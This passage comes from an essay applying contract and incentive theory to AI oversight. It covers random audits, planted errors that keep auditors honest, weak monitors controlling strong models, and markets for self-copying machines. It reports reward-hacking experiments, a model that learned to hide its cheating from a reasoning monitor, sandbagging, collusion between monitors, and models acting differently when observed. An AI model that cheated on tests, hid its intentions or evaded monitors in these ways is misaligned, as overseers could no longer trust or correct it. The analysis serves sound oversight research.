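| Auditor | 4 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.03 |
| Auditor | 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.8% | 0.01 |
| Auditor, at half the audit cost | 4 | 25% | 56% | 32.8% | 0.11 |
| Principal | 4 | just over 25% | 100% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Principal | 8 | just over 12.5% | 100% | 0 | 0.84 |

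If the principal commits to auditing slightly more than a quarter of the work, the solver never benefits from misconduct and always behaves well. The audits then find nothing, so an auditor that was free to choose would stop auditing. The principal can prevent this by letting a random number generator pick the work to audit. A heavier penalty helps her if she makes this commitment, because she can deter the solver with fewer audits, but otherwise it makes her slightly worse off.

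Real audits make mistakes. If an audit detects misconduct with probability *d* and wrongly condemns good work with probability *f*, deterrence requires

*q* × (*d* − *f*) × (reward − penalty) > gain from misconduct.

With *d* at 0.8, *f* at 0.1 and a gap of 4, the principal has to audit about 36 percent of the work instead of 25 percent.

When rewards take no resources to give, as in training, the principal could make the gap between reward and penalty enormous and audit almost nothing. But a solver also makes honest mistakes, and an audit may not distinguish these from misconduct. Suppose the solver gets 1 for work that passes and 0 for declining a task, and the principal audits a quarter of the work. If a wrong answer caught by an audit scores −7, the solver should attempt only tasks that it has more than a 50 percent chance of getting right. If it scores −39, the solver should decline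 anything it isn't at least 90 percent sure of. This caution is useful when a wrong answer is dangerous, but on easier work it wastes most of what the solver can do.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues respond to the game's instability by adjusting the rewards during training. Because models change only gradually, a controller that keeps changing their rewards might hold them close to the ideal, which is good conduct with few audits, even though this isn't an equilibrium. They prefer to train the auditor too, because a solver can learn to exploit a monitor that never changes. A fixed method of auditing has this weakness, but a fixed audit rate doesn't if the work to be audited is chosen at random.

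One experiment tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor reads the program and either passes it or writes one test that it expects the program to fail. Software then runs the auditor's test and a set of reference tests, so training uses the true result as well as the auditor's opinion.

Each of 80 rounds trains the solver, then the auditor, and then measures how well the pair serves the principal. A controller uses these measurements to choose the next round's rewards from eight options. It favours options that have done well but keeps trying those with few measurements so far.

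Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: training the solver alone for the same number of steps, training both models with a fixed reward for correctness, and training both with a fixed set of more detailed rewards. They counted a wrong program as a hallucination because the solver could have declined to answer. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all answers to problems kept out of training.

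| Training | Hallucinations at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The adaptive version's rate started at 61.9 percent and ended 52 percent lower than the best alternative's final rate. On 400 problems from another test, LiveCodeBench, its solver hallucinated 56.8 percent of the time, 32 percent less than the 84 percent rate with the fixed reward for correctness.

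Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer problems than the solver with the fixed reward. The published rates imply that it declined or failed to finish more than 27 percent of the problems. Measured by the principal's own values, it did worse than the model before training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the problems being harder than those on which the solver had learned when to decline.

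The experiment included only one run of each version, so chance may explain part of the difference. The controller's estimates also ranked the fixed detailed rewards among the best of its eight options, although those rewards did badly when used throughout. This suggests that changing the rewards was itself useful, as the theory predicts, but one run can't establish that. The experiment also relied on reference tests that show whether a program works. For a task without such tests, the penalty would depend on a reviewer, who can be wrong or fail to check the work.

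### Who audits the auditor?

Selecting work for audit at random doesn't ensure that the auditor examines it. If the solver always behaves well, an auditor can pass everything unread and never make a mistake.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for its monitoring, even when monitoring is costly and only the monitor knows what it saw. The contract relies on virtual enforcement, in which the agent almost always does what the principal wants, with rare exceptions that give the monitor something to find.

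With software, the principal can create the exceptions by planting errors. Suppose she plants an error in 1 percent of the pieces of work she sends to the auditor, pays 30 for each one it flags, and deducts 0.6 for each good piece it flags. Examining a piece costs the auditor 0.2, so an auditor that examines every piece earns an average of 0.1 per piece. Passing everything unread earns nothing, and flagging everything unread loses 0.29 per piece. The auditor therefore examines the work, provided it can't tell planted errors from real ones. Tests of a misaligned agent have to meet the same condition.

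The auditor might also collude with the solver. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies guardians who watch one another in a chain and have no ethical motives. If any two neighbours can agree to avoid a punishment that hurts them both, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded. Training rewards may count as unbounded, since the principal can raise them freely. Once the models are in use, the principal may have only limited penalties, such as shutting a model down.

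Several auditors are less likely than one to miss misconduct if their failures are independent. Three such auditors that each catch half of all misconduct would together miss an eighth of it, but three copies of one model might all miss the same half. Agarwal and colleagues add that auditors may leave the work to one another or copy one another's false alarms.

### Machines that discipline one another

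Bergemann and colleagues develop three schemes in which one AI helps control another. The schemes differ in what the principal can observe. In the first, she can't check the state of the world, so she scores each agent's report by comparing it with the other's.

Suppose a software update is safe or unsafe with equal probability. If it is safe, two agents both get a green signal. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red signal and the other gets green. The principal wants both agents to install the update only if it is safe, but each agent always prefers to install it. An agent with a green signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's is green too, while an agent with a red signal knows that the other's is green. She pays each agent according to both reports:

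| Agent's own report | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Red | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a green signal averages 5/9 by reporting green and 1/3 by reporting red. An agent with a red signal gets 1 by reporting red and 7/9 by reporting green. The principal then tells both agents what to do, forbids any other action, and adjusts the rewards to cancel their preference for installing. Both obey, and she gets the right decision every time without seeing the state.

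The principal has to know what each signal implies about the other agent's signal, and the agents must not act as a team. If both agreed to always report green, each would get 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 from reporting honestly, and they would install every update. An agent with a red signal would gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium. But copies of a single model might follow the same policy without an agreement.

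Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment that gives the idea some support. Researchers used such scores to choose training examples for a model that earlier training had made deceptive, and the model recovered most of its lost accuracy.

The second scheme suits a principal who sees both agents' actions but not the state or the agents' biases, and who knows only how the two biases are related. In the simplest case the biases are equal and opposite, so when one agent aims 0.3 too high, the other aims 0.3 too low. The principal can then penalise the agents for disagreeing. If each agent loses 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, on top of its usual loss from missing its own target, their actions end up only 0.03 too high and 0.03 too low. A heavier penalty reduces these errors further.

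A penalty for disagreement removes only the difference between the agents' biases. If both aim 0.3 too high, they already agree, so the penalty does nothing. If one aims 0.3 too high and the other 0.1 too low, they end up 0.12 and 0.08 too high, close to their average bias of 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues' full scheme can also correct unequal biases if they have opposite signs and the principal knows exactly how one depends on the other, because she can then work out both from the size of the disagreement. She can't do this if the biases are unrelated, and the best scheme for that case is an open problem.

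### A weak monitor and a strong actor

In the third scheme, a weak but more trusted AI, the monitor, controls a stronger one, the actor. The actor sees the state and has a bias, as in the cap model. The monitor can't see the state or do the task, but it can see the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, which the principal knows.

She can give the monitor one of three powers. It can approve or reject the actor, with a default action of 0.5 after a rejection. It can limit the actor's permissions, for instance with a cap. Or it can set the actor's rewards. The table gives her average loss when the monitor's own bias is 0.1.

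| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can set rewards replaces the actor's bias with its own. This helps the principal a lot if the actor is badly biased and hurts her otherwise. A monitor that sets permissions gives the biased actor a cap of 0.9, where the principal would have chosen 0.7. A monitor that can only approve or reject lets the biased actor go ahead, although the principal would do slightly better with the default, which gives her a loss of 0.083.

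The principal should let the monitor only approve or reject if there is less than a 9 percent chance that the actor has a bias of 0.3. If the chance is between 9 and 12 percent, she should let the monitor set permissions, and if it is above 12 percent, she should let the monitor set rewards.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how to get the best possible outcome from a biased monitor. The monitor reports the actor's bias, and a fixed formula sets a reward for the actor that cancels the reported bias. With that reward alone, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 could get the result it wants by understating the actor's bias by 0.1. The formula therefore also includes rewards for two extreme actions, which tempt the actor only when the report is wrong.

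With the extremes at 1.6 and −0.6, if the monitor understates the actor's bias by 0.1, the actor jumps to 1.6 in a tenth of cases. This would triple the monitor's average loss, from 0.01 to 0.03, so the monitor reports honestly. The actor then does exactly what the principal wants. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

However, an honest monitor that misreads the actor's bias triggers the same extreme actions. If its reading is 0.03 too high or too low, with equal probability, the principal loses 0.012 on average, compared with 0.011 if she lets the same monitor set the rewards freely. The scheme therefore needs a very precise reading of the actor's goals, which current methods of reading models don't provide.

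### Do models respond to incentives?

These schemes depend on rewards and penalties changing what a model does. Training rewards directly change the model, and Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in that sense. If a model has already been trained and reads about a penalty, the penalty works only if the model takes it into account.

In an early experiment, *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) tested whether models behave differently when observed. Two OpenAI models had to buy a car for a customer who preferred an electric one, but their instructions also told them to represent the oil company Shell and described them as deeply committed to it. GPT-3.5 bought a petrol car in 62 to 77 percent of trials when told that Shell would see its explanation, and in 0 to 9 percent when Shell would not see it. GPT-4 bought the petrol car almost every time in both cases. Both models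 are long out of date, and the experiment involved no payments or penalties, so it shows only that telling a model others will see its explanation can affect its choice.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* tested whether promising a model a reward improves its performance. In 240 runs on 60 office tasks, half the prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Without extra resources, the model succeeded 90 percent of the time with the neutral prompt and 87 percent with the promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success rose to 100 percent when the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with more room to reason and any failed task could be tried a second time.

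The paper presents this as evidence that real resources, unlike words, motivate agents. But a stronger model with a second attempt would do better whether or not it cared about rewards, so the result provides little evidence about motivation. The test of the promise was also weak, because models nearly always succeeded in three of the four kinds of task, leaving only 15 tasks where extra effort could have improved the outcome.

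*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that telling agents how their work would be judged had a large effect on how often they cheated. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. With no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did.

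Vaid also let agents see their teammates' work. By Becker's reasoning, seeing a teammate penalised for cheating should discourage agents from copying it. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 96 percent cheated too. When they also saw that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 percent still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Only 7 percent of agents had cheated when working alone.

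These agents faced no real penalty themselves, so the experiment doesn't fully test deterrence. They could also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest work always failed. Even so, an auditor that catches cheating but leaves the rejected work where others can read it may cause more cheating than it prevents. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting that work would stop this.

Checking work before accepting it seems to help more than reversing the decision later. A warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20 percent when a teammate's cheat had no label, but cheating reached 82 percent despite the same warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

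Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. A principal therefore can't assume a penalty that works on one model will work on another.

Penalties during training change a model more reliably, though not always in the intended way. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a monitor that read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. In the solver's game, this lowers the chance that an audit detects misconduct. With a gain of 1 and a gap of 4, the principal can't deter the solver even by auditing everything if that chance is below a quarter.

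## When the agent is the firm that runs the machine

A firm cares about money, so a principal can influence it with fines and payments, even if these might not influence its machine. But the firm chooses the algorithm, has its own aims, and may gain if nobody else can read the algorithm. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator overseeing a lender whose algorithm scores how likely each applicant is to repay. The lender wants the most accurate scores, while the regulator also cares about, for example, how scores differ between racial groups or how the loans would perform in a recession.

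The algorithm may be too complex for the regulator to read, or the lender may want to protect it as a trade secret. She can either require a formula with few enough variables that she can read all of it, or allow a complex algorithm and check a few of its properties. The check is a linear regression of the algorithm's scores on a handful of variables, which shows how the scores vary with each one. She sets the required coefficients, and the lender may use any algorithm that matches them. Blattner and colleagues show that the lender then follows her instructions on those variables and uses the rest as it prefers.

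### What to check

Suppose a lender knows two facts about each applicant: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Half the applicants have defaulted and half have a credit line, and the two are independent. The lender starts from a 75 percent chance of repayment. It takes off 15 points for a past default and adds 15 for a clean record, then adds 5 for a credit line and takes off 5 for none. The regulator is worried about recessions, when people with these credit lines are worse risks, so she wants the 5 points reversed but agrees with the lender about everything else.

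| Rule | Error in every score, by the regulator's standard |
|---|---|
| No rule | 10 points |
| The lender may use only past defaults | 5 points |
| The lender may use both facts, and she checks the effect of past defaults | 10 points |
| The lender may use both facts, and she checks the effect of the credit line | 0 |

Checking the credit line removes the whole conflict between her and the lender. Past defaults move the scores three times as much, but she and the lender already agree about those defaults, so checking them changes nothing.

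A smaller conflict also favours the complex algorithm. If the lender subtracted 2.5 points for having a credit line and added 2.5 for not having one, its scores would be off by only 2.5 points without any check, compared with 5 under the simple formula.

In general, let *f* be the algorithm the lender would choose freely and *g* the one the regulator would choose. Let *S* be the variables she checks and *T* the variables a simple formula may use, each with a constant. She does better with a complex algorithm and a check if and only if

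min E[(*f* − *g* − *β*·*x*ₛ)²] < min E[(*g* − *γ*·*x*ₜ)²],

where the coefficients *β* and *γ* make each side as small as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement that her check misses. The right side is the part of her own ideal that the simple formula can't express. Requiring full transparency is therefore inefficient whenever the conflict is easier to describe than the ideal algorithm.

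She should therefore check the variables that best predict the disagreement. Many standard tools for explaining algorithms instead identify the variables that best summarise the scores, which would lead her to check past defaults. If her concern is a gap between racial groups, she should check the variables that best predict an applicant's group, even if they predict repayment poorly.

A simple formula can create a conflict between a hospital and the vendor of its testing algorithm. The hospital may care about different patients from those the vendor used to build the algorithm. If both want the best prediction for each patient, a sufficiently flexible algorithm suits them both. But if a simple formula leaves out a relevant diagnosis, making it more accurate for some patients can make it less accurate for others, so the best formula for the vendor's patients may not be the best for the hospital's.

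### Credit cards and minority applicants

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the algorithms on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The lender's complex algorithm combined many decision trees and used 518 variables to predict whether a customer would default within two years. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses but kept it out of the algorithm. The simple formulas and the checks each used five variables.

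The table shows the results when the lender approves everyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repayment. Gaps are the majority's advantage in percentage points, and prediction error is the average squared error.

| Algorithm | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, check that best summarises the scores | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
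| Complex, check aimed at the conflict | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, chosen by the regulator | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

With the targeted check, the gap in approvals almost disappears, and the scores are more accurate than those from any simple formula. Both sides prefer the targeted check to the regulator's simple formula, even though her objective in the model penalises the gap in average scores, which is slightly smaller under the simple formula.

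The published figures imply roughly how heavily she weighs that gap against accuracy. With that weighting, the summarising check moves her about 57 percent of the way from the lender's free choice to her ideal, and the targeted check moves her about 66 percent. So most of her gain comes from having any sensible check. The simple formula leaves her about where she would be with no rule.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about error in a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whose card applications had failed, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. Without a check, the complex algorithm had an error of 0.1778 in the recession, slightly worse than the 0.1752 of the regulator's simple formula. The summarising check lowered the algorithm's error to 0.1564 and the targeted check lowered it to 0.1555. The two checks performed almost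 equally well because signs of ordinary credit risk also helped to identify people who would default in a recession.

The experiment is stronger evidence against very short formulas than against readable ones. An ordinary linear formula using all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the complex algorithm's 0.0934. The five-variable limit therefore accounted for about 85 percent of the accuracy that the lender lost with its simple formula. A regulator with a computer can examine 518 coefficients, though she may struggle to say what they mean together.

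The regulator also needs a lot of information to set the check. Blattner and colleagues worked out the required coefficients by training the regulator's ideal algorithm on the same data. A regulator who could do that might just give the lender her algorithm. One without the data or the staff would have to guess the coefficients, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse the outcome would be for her if she guessed badly.

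### Secrecy as a choice

Blattner and colleagues treat the limit on what the regulator can see as fixed, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that firms often choose it. They treat companies and government bodies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Such an agent may defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a published algorithm or that competitors would copy it. Either claim may be true, but secrecy can also hide bias or shirking, so Cofone and Strandburg think no one should accept these claims at face value.

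They define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that wins people favourable decisions they don't deserve. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count against her isn't gaming.

Cofone and Strandburg also think people overstate how much an algorithm's complexity prevents disclosure. Even if nobody can explain how a neural network reached a particular score, the firm can describe the network's training data and main design choices.

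A court can't easily test a firm's claim to secrecy without seeing what the firm is hiding. Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking first at how often the algorithm is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups. Publishing these error patterns gives little help to competitors or to applicants who want to cheat. If the errors lean heavily one way or differ strongly between groups, the law should presume that the firm owes further disclosure unless it can justify the pattern. Disclosure can also be partial, with a regulator seeing details that competitors don't.

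For example, a hospital's algorithm might order many needless tests and miss very few necessary ones. This could happen because the hospital profits from testing, or because missing an illness is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The pattern justifies asking the hospital for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the hospital did anything wrong.

In lending, half of the pattern is hard to observe because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues' data has no repayment records for rejected applicants. A lender that wrongly rejects minority applicants who would have repaid may therefore leave little evidence of it.

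The timing of a test also matters. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that a regulator can test an algorithm after the firm has trained it and before anyone uses it, which she usually can't do with a loan officer's judgment. Testing the algorithm targets what the lender controlled, whereas fining the lender for defaults would partly punish it for a bad economy. If tests are expensive, the regulator can save them for firms whose results look suspicious, but by then some of the harm has happened. Testing before use also helps only if the firm then uses the algorithm it submitted.

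### A buyer who can't see which model ran

A company that buys answers from an AI provider constantly faces a hidden-action problem, because the provider can charge for its best model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* cites research finding that the switch is hard to detect from the answers alone, and proposes paying for quality instead.

Suppose a good answer is worth 4 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. The provider's best model costs 1 per answer to run and gives good answers 90 percent of the time. Its cheap model costs nothing to run and gives good answers 30 percent of the time. If the buyer can't tell good answers from bad ones when she pays, the provider runs the cheap model whatever she offers. She then pays nothing and gets an average value of 1.2 per answer.

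If the buyer can spend 0.2 on an inspection to find out whether an answer is good, she inspects every answer and pays slightly more than 1.67 for each good one. The provider nets about 0.5 per answer with either model, but slightly more with the best model, so it runs the best model. The buyer keeps about 1.9 after paying for the inspection. She never learns which model ran, but the provider no longer gains by switching.

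Both sides are better off than before. The provider earns a rent of 0.5 because the cheap model would sometimes have produced a good answer too, and the buyer can afford to pay it because the better model is worth so much more to her. She keeps 2.1 on average before the cost of inspection, compared with 1.2 without inspection, so inspection is worthwhile for her if it costs less than 0.9 per answer.

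More precise inspection would give the buyer more of the gains. If it revealed which model the provider used, she could pay just over 1 for using the best one, and the rent would almost disappear. But inspection can also cost as much as the work would gain. *Adaptive Contracts* gives an example in which the work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1, and an inspection costs another 1.

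The buyer can save money by inspecting at random. If she inspects one answer in ten and pays 16.7 for each good one she finds, the provider's incentives stay the same and inspection costs her an average of 0.02 per answer. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying 1,670 costs even less. There is no best contract, because she can always save more by inspecting less often and offering a larger prize. But real buyers have limited budgets, and a provider that dislikes risk would refuse such a contract. *Adaptive Contracts* therefore considers buyers who can't commit to a rate of inspection, or who may only reduce the payment after an inspection. Under the second restriction, inspecting half the answers in the example would raise the average payment from 1.5 to about 3.2, so she should keep inspecting all of them.

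An adaptive contract uses a free but rough signal to decide which answers to inspect at a cost. The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with ratings of different models' answers. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and its price was set at the cost of human raters. The experiment assumed that an answer that beat GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the buyer.

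In the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers. She pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for any long one. Length helps her tell which model wrote an answer because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, despite being cheaper to run. The contract makes GPT-4o the provider's best choice and leaves the buyer with $1.00 per answer on average, 14 percent more than the best contract that doesn't adapt.

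These are calculations from old models' ratings, and no provider took part. A real provider could also tell a cheap model to write longer or shorter answers, an option the calculations leave out.

A second experiment used coding problems. Two tests served as the rough signal and eight more as the inspection. When tests were cheap, the buyer did best to run the extra eight after the code passed both of the first two. At a higher price, she did best to run them only after the code failed both, and at a still higher price, she did best not to run them at all.

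### If the machine doesn't do what the firm wants

All these results treat the machine as the firm's tool, with no goals of its own. The lender's algorithm gives an applicant the same score in the regulator's test as in real use, and the provider determines the quality of the answers by choosing a model.

Suppose the provider runs its best model, but the model holds back and gives a good answer only half the time. At a price of 1.67 per good answer, the provider now loses money on that model and does better with the cheap one. To get the provider to run its best model, the buyer would have to pay 5 per good answer, or 2.5 on average, for work worth only 2 to her. She can't tell a sandbagging model from a provider that is cutting costs, and a higher payment fixes only the cost-cutting.

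A different weakness of the regulator's check is that it depends on her knowing which variables to check. She knows how the lender makes money, so she can tell where its interests depart from hers, but she has no such guide to the goals of a misaligned machine. If she checks the wrong variables, the check achieves nothing, as in the third row of the first table. A regression also describes averages, so it can miss rare errors. If a machine wrongly raised the score of one applicant in 10,000 by 50 points, the average score would change by 0.005 points, which no one would notice.

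Making the firm liable for harm still gives it a reason to look for such behaviour, and it can see more of the machine than a regulator can. But the firm is the principal in its own hidden-type problem, because it does not know what its machine is pursuing. A fine can make the firm try harder to find out, but does not give it a method that works.

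## A market in machines that copy themselves

A firm that doesn't know what its machine is pursuing may still end up with a good one if good machines earn more than bad ones. Markets often work this way with people, as when a shopper gets decent bread without knowing what the baker wants. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether prices can do the same for machines that help produce more machines. They study the danger that a machine that makes slightly too many copies of itself will gradually replace the others.

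In the model, the market can stay efficient if buyers know exactly how much each machine copies itself, but if they know this only almost exactly, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume. Such a large difference between perfect and nearly perfect transparency is surprising, and much of it comes from a few assumptions about measurement and about what buyers do with a machine they find suspicious.

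### The machine economy

A machine in this model is a unit of hardware plus the software that runs it. Its type is a number *h*. Once switched on, it makes up to *h* copies of itself and turns its remaining output into goods for people. It has no goals and doesn't respond to rewards.

Each profit-maximising firm buys one machine, chooses how much electricity to give it, and sells the copies and goods it produces. People own the firms and the fixed supply of electricity. They can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite its software. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots and AI systems that help train other AI systems, and treat copying as a simplified model of any automated production that helps AI spread. Another case would be an AI purchasing adviser that recommended slightly more AI than its client needed.

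For example, suppose *H* machines share 100 units of electricity and produce 400*H*/(*H* + 100) units of output, and each machine wears out after one period.

| Machines | Output | Output needed to replace the machines | Goods left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The best number of machines is 100. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output: one copy of itself and one unit of goods. So the efficient type is *h* = 1.

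A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every firm maximises its profit, no firm makes a profit that would attract newcomers, and supply equals demand for machines, electricity and goods. In the example, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods each cost 1. A firm with an efficient machine spends 1 on electricity, earns 1 from goods, and recovers the price of its machine by selling the copy.

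Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if it survives small mutations. Suppose a few machines appear with slightly different software, perhaps because of a copying error, and are too rare to affect prices. The equilibrium is unstable if any mutant of this kind would multiply faster than the existing machines, which exactly replace themselves.

### When buyers know the type

With perfect transparency, each type of machine has its own price. Ely and Szentes show that every equilibrium is then efficient and that some are stable.

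Suppose a mutant uses one unit of electricity to produce 1.01 copies of itself and 0.99 units of goods. If nobody will pay for machines of its type, its owner earns 0.99 and spends 1 on electricity. No other amount of electricity would make it profitable, so the owner unplugs it and the mutant dies out.

But the mutant's price doesn't have to be zero. Suppose every machine sells for 1, whatever its type. The owner of the mutant then earns 2 in total, the same as everyone else, and has no reason to unplug it. The number of mutants grows by 1 percent per generation. This is also an equilibrium with perfect transparency, and it isn't stable.

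At that price, the extra copies are worth something only because the next buyer expects to resell copies too. Transparency lets buyers refuse to take part, but the theorem proves only that there are prices at which they refuse, not that a market would arrive at those prices.

### When buyers know nothing

If nobody can tell one type from another, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. Ely and Szentes find two kinds of equilibrium. One is efficient and has 100 machines in their example. In the other, 300 machines share the electricity, each gets just enough to copy itself once, and people consume nothing. Machines and electricity are then free, because neither produces anything that people want.

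The efficient equilibrium is unstable, because any type with *h* above 1 gets the usual unit of electricity and makes more than one copy. The other equilibrium is stable, because electricity is spread so thinly that no machine can make more than one copy, and any type that makes fewer dies out.

Ely and Szentes show that rare mutants can invade the efficient equilibrium, and that nothing can invade the equilibrium without consumption. They don't analyze the transition from the first to the second, during which firms have more machines and fewer goods. Scrapping surplus machines at random wouldn't stop the mutants, because it would remove the same share of both types.

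The complete loss of consumption also depends on people having no other use for electricity. If households could benefit from using electricity directly, they wouldn't give it away, so it would have a positive price. A firm whose machine made only copies would then lose money. Mutants could still invade the efficient equilibrium, but people would never end up with less than their electricity is worth to them at home.

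### When buyers have a good but imperfect signal

Ely and Szentes consider the case between these two the most realistic. Before buying a machine, the buyer sees a reading of how many copies its parent machine made. The reading equals the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*, so a smaller *a* means a more accurate reading.

In the efficient equilibrium, every machine makes one copy and readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers know this, so they treat all readings in that range the same. A reading above 1 + *a* can only come from a machine that makes more than one copy.

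To be as hard on the mutant as possible, suppose that buyers destroy all of its copies whenever the reading is above 1 + *a*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*. A mutant that makes *h* copies escapes detection with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), so its numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

This expression equals 1 at *h* = 1, and the mutant can invade if the expression rises as *h* increases above 1. Its slope at *h* = 1 is 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) is the density of the error at *a*, the upper edge of its range, and measures how likely errors near the maximum are. Ely and Szentes assume that the density falls continuously to zero at this edge. The slope is then 1, however small *a* is, so some mutant can always invade.

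Suppose, for example, that the density is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls to zero at −*a* and *a*. A mutant that makes 1 + *d* copies, with *d* no larger than *a*, gets caught with probability *d*²/(2*a*²). Halving *d* halves the mutant's advantage but cuts its risk to a quarter, so a small enough mutation always gives a net advantage.

With *a* at 0.1 and *h* at 1.01, the mutant gets caught 0.5 percent of the time. Its numbers grow by a factor of at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495 per generation, or about 140-fold in 1,000 generations. If it started as one machine in a million, it would by then be about one in 7,000. The table shows the results for other levels of accuracy, using the mutant with the fastest guaranteed growth in each case.

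| Largest error, *a* | Copies the mutant makes | Guaranteed growth per generation | Generations to grow 140-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.038 | 1.0193 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 1.010 | 1.0050 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.0025 | 1.0012 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.00005 | 99,000 |

So a more accurate reading slows the guaranteed growth but doesn't prevent the invasion. Halving the error makes the mutant take about four times as long to spread. Whether that delay matters depends on the length of a generation, which isn't part of the model. 1,000 generations take six weeks if each is an hour of copying, but 500 years if each is a new model released every six months.

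### The shape of the error

The result changes if large errors are as common as small ones, so that the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −*a* and *a*. Its density is then 1/(2*a*) right up to the edge, and the slope of the growth bound at *h* = 1 is 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is negative whenever *a* is below 0.5. With *a* at 0.1, a mutant that makes 1.01 copies gets caught 5 percent of the time, so the bound on its growth is 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96, and mutants that make more copies do worse.

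The bound then no longer settles whether mutants can invade, since it is only a lower limit on growth. In the example, whether they can invade depends on the price of ordinary machines, which the model does not determine because a firm with an efficient machine sells exactly as many machines as it buys.

If ordinary machines sell for nothing, the efficient equilibrium is stable. The buyer of a machine with an impossible reading knows that it copies too much, that its copies are worthless, and that its goods won't cover the cost of its electricity. The buyer leaves it unplugged, as they would with perfect transparency, and the mutant line shrinks by 4 percent per generation.

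If ordinary machines sell for 1, the buyer keeps the suspicious machine running, because its copies will get new readings, mostly normal, and will also sell for 1. A discount for the bad reading only makes the suspicious machine a better buy. The mutant then grows by the full 1 percent per generation. A price that reflects a single reading does less to limit the mutant than a price that reflects the type, because copies inherit the type but not the reading.

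Ely and Szentes's argument works as long as the density at the edge is below 1, even if it isn't zero. But when *a* is small, the density has to be high over most of its range, so an error that stops abruptly will usually break the argument. Real measurement errors more often tail off, which favours their assumption.

### Buyers who ignore warnings

The model also allows errors that follow a bell curve, so an error can be any size. An efficient machine could then produce any reading, so buyers never react to one. Even when the typical error is tiny and the reading is enormous, they attribute it to bad luck. The mutant grows by the full factor *h*, as it would with no signal.

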